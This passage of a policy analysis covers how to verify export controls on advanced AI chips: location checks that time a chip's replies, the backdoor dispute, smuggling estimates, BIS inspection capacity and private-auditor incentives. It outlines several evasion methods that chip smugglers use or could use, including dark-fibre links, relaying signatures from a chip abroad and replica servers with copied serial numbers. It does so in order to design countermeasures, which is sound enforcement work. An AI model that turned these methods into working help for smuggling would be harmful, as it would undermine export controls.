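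Cost is a small obstacle, since a $2 million evaluation would add $4 to each chip if the designer sold 500,000. Time is a bigger problem, because Nvidia now introduces new data-centre chips about once a year. If a laboratory started with the first finished chips and took 18 months, the next generation would go on sale six months before the certificate arrived. By then the older chip would have lost much of its export value, though it might stay in use for years.

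Evaluators could start earlier, with the design documents, since a major new chip design takes about three years, but they would still need finished chips for the physical tests. A more promising approach is to use the same security module in several generations of chips. Common Criteria already allows evaluators of smart card software to reuse the results of an earlier evaluation of the chip it runs on. Burga similarly suggested a fast track for chips with safeguards that BIS had already approved.

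Each new generation of chip would still need tests, even if it reused a secure module. The module can block a licence renewal, but this has no effect if the rest of the chip can run without the module. The laboratory would have to check that the processor depends on the module and that the meter covers any new computing units. This should take less time than a full evaluation.

None of these evaluations would fit into the 60 days that Burga's draft allowed before location checks could qualify, so the first certificates would have had to rely mainly on the designer's own evidence. BIS could make such certificates provisional and require a laboratory's report within, say, a year, but some chips would leave the country before anyone found out whether their safeguards worked.

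### The backdoor dispute

A buyer may want to know what the safeguards allow a foreign government to do. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking and claims by US experts that Nvidia could already track and disable its chips. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

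Nvidia denied the allegation and rejected the whole class of features. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes its statement, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argued that hackers could exploit any deliberate weakness, and pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that the US National Security Agency designed with built-in government access.

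The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, overstates what the bill does when it replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The June amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but it also does not forbid companies from building one, and it leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged.

Opponents also object even to location checks alone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that requiring them could make US chips less secure. The concern is reasonable because any added software can contain flaws, but the risk depends on what the software can do. A program that only signs a reply to a server gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can shut the chip down. An evaluation could confirm which kind of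 program a chip contains.

Nvidia now accepts some checks on its customers. In December 2026 it said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. Nvidia can require this and still refuse kill switches, because reporting a chip's location does not disable it.

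Expiring licences are harder to classify. CNAS says offline licensing does not imply the power to shut a chip down at will, because the owner knows in advance how much work the licence allows. But the issuer can decline to renew a licence, which for a Chinese data centre would in practice work like a kill switch with a few months' warning.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that open designs and joint inspection could satisfy both sides. Engineers from rival countries would publish the design and justify each choice, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce. International staff would watch production, and inspectors would take random devices apart to compare them with the published design. (Arms-control experts have faced a similar problem with measuring equipment that two rival states must both trust.)

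Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one device in 1,000. If a batch contains *n* altered devices, the chance of picking at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 1,000 altered devices, the chance of detection is 63 percent, but with 100 it is under 10 percent. Sampling could therefore expose an attempt to alter chips for a large secret data centre. It would offer little protection against the theft of an AI model, because one compromised device might be enough.

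If the two sides could not agree on a design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only when both processors gave the same answer. Neither side could use a backdoor in its own processor to get around the rules. But each would have a kill switch, because it could stop the device by making its processor give a different answer. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority, though the two sides would have to find a third manufacturer they both trusted.

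An open design also doesn't settle who controls the signing keys. If only a US company or agency could sign firmware and licences, China would still depend on US permission, even if its engineers had inspected every circuit. Petrie and colleagues suggest that rule changes could require approval from several governments. That might reassure China, but the US would have to give up the power to tighten the rules on its own.

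## How can anyone check where exported chips are?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though nobody has a firm count. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times, randomly varying unknowns such as order sizes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies outside China, buy in bulk from server makers and re-export part of each order.

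In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates how much AI computing power had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would make up about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the diversion alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volumes they handle, which gave 700,000.

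The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems. The dealer model draws heavily on CNAS, so the two organisations' results are not independent. Two cases, involving the US server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade. Press reports put those imports at 136,000 chips or more, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China.

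Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but goods that pass through a third port can also cause such mismatches. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as Caro recounted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

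### Timing a reply

Satellite positioning works badly for this purpose. The signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message instead. IAPS is a US think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how such a system could work:

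1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key. Most AI chips cannot handle the exchange themselves, so the ordinary processor beside them passes the messages on.
3. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock.
4. The landmark repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only slow a reply down.
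5. Other landmarks do the same. Each result gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

The radius of each circle comes from the time a signal needs to travel there and back:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 200 × 1 / 2 = 100 kilometres away by fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 milliseconds to reply. The 1-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because the 100-kilometre circle also covers data centres across the border in Malaysia.

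Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. The landmark could subtract a standard signing time, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip appear closer than it is.

### Fast replies and slow ones

An owner can easily delay a reply, by holding it back or sending it on a detour, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves little. IAPS illustrates this with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 kilometres. That circle includes much of China and all of Japan, so an honest owner in Tokyo with a poor connection could get the same result.

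Poor connections are common because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer on average than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. One remedy is to learn how delay usually relates to distance in each region and use that to draw smaller circles. The unsigned outline suggests a curve based on 95 percent of past measurements.

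However, smaller circles make cheating easier. A smuggler could lease dark fibre (unused cable) and send replies faster than the internet usually would over that distance. IAPS estimated that a line of about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre would prevent this, but a radio or laser link might still beat it, since light travels faster through air and space. If the distance were calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip at most 150 kilometres from the landmark, and no technology could beat that limit. But IAPS warned that such a strict system might fail more than half the time to clear chips that are where their owners say they are.

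Recent measurements suggest that the number of nearby landmarks matters most. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented AI chips from cloud companies and timed their connections. Their first attempt used 30 widely spread landmarks. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and they could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine advertised as being in Sofia. With 168 landmarks, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest landmark received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. They placed an older chip, which had fewer landmarks nearby, within 270 kilometres. These results are precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but the hosts had no reason to cheat.

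### Stolen keys, false clocks and silent chips

A smuggler who copied a chip's key could send the chip to China and leave a decoy in Singapore to answer the landmark. To prevent this, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing.

Their program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish depends on the individual chip and on a random number from the landmark. In a test on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better of two runs raised this to 100 percent.

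Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, though, which is a serious problem for measuring distance. An owner who made the program 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, more than the 26 milliseconds a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. The fingerprint would have to run far faster before it could replace the key. Tee and Happel have also not yet tested whether the fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages or changes temperature.

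An attacker could also target the landmarks, which are ordinary servers. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Sheng and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) to give usable results even when some servers report false data. Landmarks can also be wrong without an attack. Alpay and Alpay had to discard one because its reply time showed that its registered position was physically impossible.

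The biggest gap in this method is that it works only on chips that are switched on and connected. A chip in a crate, a warehouse or a disconnected server in Shenzhen can't respond. The lack of a response is informative only if there is a register of which chips should be responding and a deadline for new ones to start. If owners had 90 days to install their chips, for example, smuggled chips could go unnoticed for that long. Even then, the landmarks would show that the chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

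### What it costs, and what Nvidia has built

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a basic system would need a few dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At its highest price estimates, 50 landmarks would cost $150,000 to install and $325,000 a year to run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives much higher figures of up to $1 million for the chips' firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 500 H100s, so cost is not a strong argument against the method.

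Nvidia has already built a version of this, which The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described as optional software that uses the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's own servers. A company official expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, which suggests that it estimates a likely position and does not set a strict limit on where the chip could be. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips.

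The feature is part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia will require overseas cloud companies to use. The tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Megaspeed alone imported more than that. The requirement should raise the number, but it does not cover a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never claims to be a cloud provider. Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the tool's servers, so the result is not an independent certificate.

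In November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. It could make regular location checks a condition of those licences without waiting for the Chip Security Act. A US reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly promise to install Nvidia's tool if this helped get orders approved.

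### Papers, cameras and visits

Avellar and Grunewald compare timed replies with five other ways of checking a chip's location, all of which they think BIS could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Relatively established |
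| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |
| Timed replies | High | Not invasive | Novel |

"High" means that even a well-funded group with links to a state would find the method hard to evade. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. Their rating for timed replies looks generous, since they also acknowledge that dark fibre or a captured landmark could defeat the method and that it misses chips in transit.

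An auditor can trace documents by picking chips at random and following each one from the manufacturer to the data centre, comparing licences, invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. This works reasonably well for direct sales by large US companies. It becomes much harder once a distributor has sold the chips to one of many small resellers abroad, whose records BIS may have no practical way to obtain. Documents can also be false. In March 2026, US authorities arrested three people who had allegedly signed certificates stating that an order of 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not going to China (Kozlowskyj, *AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

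Video lets an auditor look inside the building without travelling. Fixed cameras can sign their footage to show which device recorded it, and each can film another to reveal tampering. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera wherever the auditor directs. AI can now generate convincing live video, so the auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. This makes the feed harder to fake, but dummy servers would still look real on genuine video.

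To check serial numbers, an on-site inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there, and often no such list exists. BIS's licence and shipping records show what a company has received over the years, not what it should still have. Only data centres with Validated End User status have to keep inventory logs for BIS. A single visit also can't show where the chips will be a week later. One order of 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was so large that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

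### Asking for a chip back

Random return requests would spare inspectors from travelling to the chips. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. The idea goes back at least to CNAS (2023), but nobody has tried it for export controls.

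A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If Megaspeed really had lost 50,000 of 136,000 chips, each request would have had a 63 percent chance of picking a chip that the company could still show. The chance of that happening seven times in a row is 0.63⁷, or about 4 percent, so seven requests would very probably have exposed the loss. Small losses are harder to find. As with the wafer samples, detecting a 1 percent loss would take about 300 requests.

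Avellar and Grunewald think the burden on honest owners would be light, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips found that technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. BIS could also lend owners a spare while it examined the original. Chips in newer systems may be harder to remove. Huang has said that one Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, so technicians would have to take out part of a much larger machine.

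The deadline is less strict than it sounds, because a smuggler who still controlled the chip could fetch it within a day. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, which would help show where the parcel was sent from. Resale is a better safeguard. Most smugglers sell the chips on, and a dealer who has sold 2,000 of them to Chinese companies would struggle to get a particular one back. The method therefore works better against brokers than against a company that secretly runs its own data centre in China.

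### The dummy servers

On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, along with two colleagues. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, that company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.

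The defendants allegedly filled the company's premises with non-working replica servers to satisfy inspectors. They put the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas to match the machines already in China. During one inspection, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

In December 2024, The Information reported that smugglers were copying the serial numbers of diverted Super Micro servers onto other machines whenever they heard an inspection was coming. Allen quoted the report in written testimony to a House committee.

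Inspecting the building might have exposed the scheme without anyone examining the servers. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. Running the servers would also have required a large grid connection, which is much harder to fake than a sticker. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion of servers would contain about 80,000 chips. At roughly 1 kilowatt each, these would draw 80 megawatts before cooling.

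A serial number is useful evidence only if it belongs to a working chip that can prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then asking chips to attest to their identity. The inspector would have a server switched on, give each chip a random number to sign, and check in the manufacturer's records that the chip's key belongs to the serial number on the label. A replica with no chip inside would fail immediately because it couldn't sign the number.

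A more careful smuggler could connect the replica to the internet and pass the inspector's number to the real chip in China, which would return a valid signature. The inspector can prevent this by first disconnecting the server from outside networks. If that would disrupt other customers, the inspector can time the reply instead. A message relayed from Singapore to Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds, while a chip in the same room can answer as soon as it has signed.

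## Who would do the checking, how often and at what cost?

An inspector can tell a real server from a replica by having its chips sign a random number, but the US government has few inspectors to send. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 25 enforcement officials abroad in July 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), and they check many kinds of goods besides AI chips and chipmaking tools.

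### What BIS can check today

BIS calls these visits end-use checks. It makes some before a shipment, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, and others afterwards, to see whether the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. Analysts search shipping and licence records for risky exports. They then notify the foreign government or the company that a check is coming, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. An officer visits the site, and a supervisor rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company had no office at its stated address.

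Very few exports lead to a visit. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS approved 642 checks on about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or one for every 14,600. Of these checks, 99 stayed open in BIS's case system for months or years, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 were waiting for an analyst to rate the result and send it to a supervisor, which should take at most ten days. Half had waited more than a year. In 13 cases, analysts had not put companies with poor results on the watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of later licence applications. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the case system cannot send reminders.

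BIS objected that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. That is fair, since some of its largest recent penalties were for illegal exports, including the Applied Materials settlement and a $95 million penalty on Cadence, which makes chip-design software. BIS has also argued that comparing its checks with all US exports understates its coverage, because most exports are outside its control or, like farm produce, too harmless to check. That argument doesn't apply to AI chips and chipmaking tools, yet Onni Aarne and Grunewald think it likely that BIS makes very few routine checks on them. They also note that a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, though Southeast Asia is a major route for smuggled chips.

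Another audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), examined controls on Russia and Belarus. It reported 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in two years, about 1,500 a year. Analysts used different methods to choose which shipments to check; one looked back 12 months and another up to five years. In a sample of 157 checks, the case system lacked supporting records for 111. For seven of those, the analysts could find no documents, not even the officer's trip report.

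Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 132 (almost 20 percent) had a result other than favourable. BIS presented this as evidence that its checks work, but 94 of the 132 results were "unverified", which means BIS had failed to establish what happened to the goods. The auditors asked BIS to work out how many checks would be enough, but it declined, saying an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush.

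The Trump administration has asked Congress for much more money. In the table, the totals for the whole agency come from the trade lawyer Torres (2026) and the enforcement figures from Kessler.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency's budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
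| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the overseas staff at 12 export control officers in June 2025, and it had already grown from that number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that each enforcement officer was then handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

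In the two years that the Russia audit covered, BIS had 11 officers abroad, and they made most of its 1,500 checks a year. That is at most about 136 per officer, so 65 officers working at the same pace could make up to 8,800 a year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) describes how travelling teams of two agents make 25 to 30 checks in a week in countries without a resident officer. At five or six visits a day, the agents can confirm that a company exists and has received its goods, but they have little time to open servers or study a fab's records. The subcommittee also cited a former official who recalled only one BIS employee proficient in Mandarin.

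### Accredited private auditors

Aarne and Grunewald propose that private companies make most of the visits under BIS's supervision. Importers of certain goods, such as AI chips or chipmaking tools, would have to hire an audit firm that BIS had accredited. BIS would also approve the firm's plan for detecting diversion. The firm would carry out the plan, mainly through random inspections, and tell BIS if it found evidence of a violation. BIS could penalise the firm if it failed to carry out the plan.

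BIS could create this duty by adding a condition to individual licences. It could also write a licence exception that would let a sale go ahead without the usual licence if the importer used an approved auditor. Importers would have a reason to want the audit, because it would spare them the wait for a licence. But BIS would lose the chance to examine each sale beforehand, so it would rely more on the auditor.

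Aarne and Grunewald would let several kinds of company compete for the work, including the Big Four accounting firms, testing and certification companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, and new specialists. They would also let manufacturers such as Nvidia and ASML compete, although these companies would then be auditing their own customers.

Avellar and Grunewald noted in September 2026 that no such accreditation system exists yet, but they describe how an accredited auditor might inspect a data centre. Before the visit, the owner would send the export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who would meet the auditor. The auditor would compare a random sample of chips with the inventory, take photographs that record the time and place, and upload them to a BIS database with a report of any discrepancies.

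The Senate subcommittee had suggested giving outsiders the narrower role of reviewing chip companies' own export-control programmes every year. Its model was the Bank Secrecy Act, under which money-transfer firms and similar businesses must have their anti-money-laundering defences independently tested. BIS reviews such programmes only when companies ask, and it reviewed just four at semiconductor-related companies between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024. These reviews can improve how a seller screens its customers, but they don't establish where the goods are, whereas Aarne and Grunewald's auditors would inspect the goods. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are buyers' statements about themselves, and that smugglers won't admit to smuggling in them.

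Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. They base this partly on BIS's experience with the Validated End User programme, which involves similar vetting, reports and site visits.

### How many inspections are enough?

Aarne and Grunewald offer the kind of calculation that BIS declined to make. They want a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, and estimate that this would take about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, with more frequent visits to larger sites. If *p* is the chance that an auditor visits a given chip's site in any one month, then:

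1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.39

The 70 sites that auditors visit in a month must therefore hold about 390,000 of the million chips, or roughly 5,600 each. That is plausible if most exported chips are in large data centres. If the chips were spread evenly over 1,000 sites, auditors would have to make about 390 visits a month.

The 95 percent is also an average over all chips, and a smuggler could do better than average by using small sites. A site with a 5 percent chance of being visited by auditors in any month would have about a 26 percent chance of a visit within six months. Shell companies that buy small batches of chips are therefore harder to catch this way than a large cloud company.

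Aarne and Grunewald put the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 a chip. With 70 × 12 = 840 inspections a year, that is about $3,000 an inspection. They say the cost is 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase value, which implies a price of $50,000 per chip. At $25,000, roughly the price of an H100, it would still be only 0.01 percent.

They treat the estimate as an upper bound because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. That seems optimistic, since $3,000 might pay for one local inspector for two or three days, including the report, but probably not for a team that has to fly in. Even if each inspection cost ten times as much, the total would be $25 million a year, or 0.05 percent of the chips' value by their figures, so cost is a weak reason to reject the proposal.

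An auditor who reaches a site also has to decide how many servers to examine. The arithmetic is the same as for random wafer samples in a fab:

| Share of servers that are fake | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the site, unless the site is very small. If each check took ten minutes, 29 checks would take about five hours, and 299 would take more than six working days. The auditor would have to pick servers at random from the inventory and test whether they work, because a site can stage an inspection with convincing labels.

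If a tenth of the servers at a site are fake, 29 checks per visit give a 94 percent chance of detection within six months. If the auditor saves time by checking only five servers per visit, the chance falls to 65 percent. BIS would see the same number of visits in both cases, so the audit plan should specify the number of checks as well as visits, and the auditor should have to submit evidence of each check.

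### What changes for chipmaking tools?

Chipmaking tools are few and large enough that auditors can locate every one instead of checking a sample. But after finding a scanner at its declared address, they still have to find out what it has been used to make.

An auditor can detect a diverted AI chip on any visit because it will be missing, unless the owner can bring it back or fake it. But a fab can pause its advanced work during a visit, so extra visits would help less than tamper-resistant exposure counters and the right to take wafers without warning.

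Aarne and Grunewald's cost estimate covers only AI chips. For a rough idea of the cost for tools, suppose four engineers spend a week in each fab every quarter, at $100,000 a visit. Auditing 30 fabs would then cost:

30 × 4 × $100,000 = $12 million a year

If each fab had $1 billion of controlled tools, checking them would cost 0.04 percent of their value, which is eight times the share for chips but still small. Finding suitable engineers may be harder than paying them. People who can read a fab's process flow have often worked for a toolmaker or another chipmaker, so the fab's owner would worry that they might leak its secrets. An auditor with many other clients in China might also hesitate to accuse a large Chinese company.

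Auditors also have more room to be lenient when they check chipmaking machines than when they check servers, which are either in the building or missing. If a scanner has averaged nine exposures per wafer on a line that should need six, the fab can say that test wafers and repeated exposures account for the difference, and the auditor has to decide whether to believe it.

### An auditor paid by the audited

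Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, the importer hires the auditor, although the importer may be diverting the goods. An auditor who reports a violation could lose that customer and deter others. Competition between auditors might lower costs, as Aarne and Grunewald expect, but it might also bring more business to auditors known for finding nothing. BIS's approval of audit plans keeps auditors from promising too little work, but it doesn't ensure that they do the work well or report the results honestly.

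The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state already required factories with a high potential for pollution to have yearly audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the existing system. For the other group they made four changes:

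- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The changes made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Factories audited under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories differ), and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that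 incentives mattered more than competence.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so the effect of each is unknown. Gujarat's regulator also had power over every factory in the study, whereas BIS would often need a foreign government to let its staff in. And a chip smuggler may have far more money at stake than a factory avoiding the cost of cleaner equipment. Still, most violators passed their audits when factories chose and paid the auditors, which is a strong reason not to let importers do the same.

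Research on factory working conditions suggests the same. *Monitoring the Monitors*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, used thousands of audits by one large firm in more than 50 countries. The researchers expected returning auditors to report fewer violations, because they might grow friendly with the managers or keep looking for the problems they had found last time. The published version, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), covered nearly 17,000 audits and found that returning auditors did report fewer violations, as did auditors who had less training or were paid by the factory instead of its customer. The researchers did not assign auditors or payment at random, so differences between the factories may explain part of the pattern.

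### Rules for assignment, pay and back-checks

BIS could keep private auditors and still avoid the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The importer would pay for the audit, but BIS would choose the auditor at random from accredited firms with the right skills and no other business with the importer. BIS should also change the people who make the visits, because the factory study suggests that returning auditors report less. Changing teams is easy at data centres, where a new team can start counting servers on its first day. Fabs are more complicated, so a team might stay for a year and then hand over its full records to a different firm.

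Importers could pay a fixed yearly charge for each chip or tool into a fund. A charge of $5 per chip would cover the inspections, by Aarne and Grunewald's estimate, and leave an equal amount for checking the auditors. The fund would pay auditors the same fee whatever they found. Any bonus should depend on accuracy, as in Gujarat, because a reward for each violation would encourage false accusations.

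To measure accuracy, BIS or a second firm would repeat some of the inspections. Suppose an auditor makes 100 visits a year and wrongly clears ten sites. If BIS repeats ten visits chosen at random, it has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false report. If it repeats 20, the chance rises to about nine in ten. Repeating a fifth of the 840 yearly inspections for a million chips would mean 168 visits, equal to about 11 percent of the checks BIS was making worldwide in 2022 and 2023.

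These repeat visits have to follow quickly, because if BIS arrived a month later and found chips missing, the auditor could say they had been there during its audit. The auditor should therefore have to keep the signed replies from the chips it tested, which would show whether it had tested working chips or only photographed labels.

A fixed fee does not protect against bribery. A smuggler who diverts 1,000 chips worth $50,000 each has $50 million at stake and could easily offer $1 million to an inspector whose firm earns $3,000 for the visit. If a back-check has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the bribe, the penalty would have to be more than $10 million for the expected penalty to exceed the bribe. Few individuals could pay that, so the threat of prison would matter more than a fine. Sending two inspectors from different firms to the riskiest sites would also make bribery harder.

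Aarne and Grunewald's penalty also has a gap, because it covers only auditors who fail to carry out their plans. An auditor could make every planned visit, overlook a room full of replicas and face no penalty. BIS should be able to penalise auditors for missing what a competent inspection would have found, and to withdraw their accreditation after repeated failures.

Private auditors can hire more staff as exports grow, but BIS would still have to read their reports, repeat some of the visits and investigate violations. If ten employees ran the programme, each would receive 84 reports a year if auditors monitored one million chips, and 420 if they monitored five million. BIS fell behind on 99 of the 642 checks it approved for China and Hong Kong over five years. It could be just as late in acting on a private auditor's warning unless it replaces its case system with one that flags overdue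 reports.

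## How do aviation, cars and medical devices certify hardware?

If BIS relied on private checkers, it would be doing what regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices already do. Manufacturers' own employees do most of the certification work on American airliners, and private companies test European cars and inspect the makers of medical devices. In each of the three industries, at least one certified product has harmed people on a large scale. Official inquiries and court cases have since established much of what went wrong.

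### An airliner's three certificates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States under rules in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). An airliner needs three approvals:

- A type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer submits drawings, test reports and calculations, and signs a statement that the design complies. The FAA can carry out its own inspections and flight tests, and must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.
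- A production certificate lets the manufacturer build the approved design in a factory whose quality system the FAA has approved.
- An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. It confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

The rules distinguish between minor and major changes that the manufacturer later makes to the design. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for safety. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any others they affect, still comply. Another company that wants to make a major change needs its own certificate.

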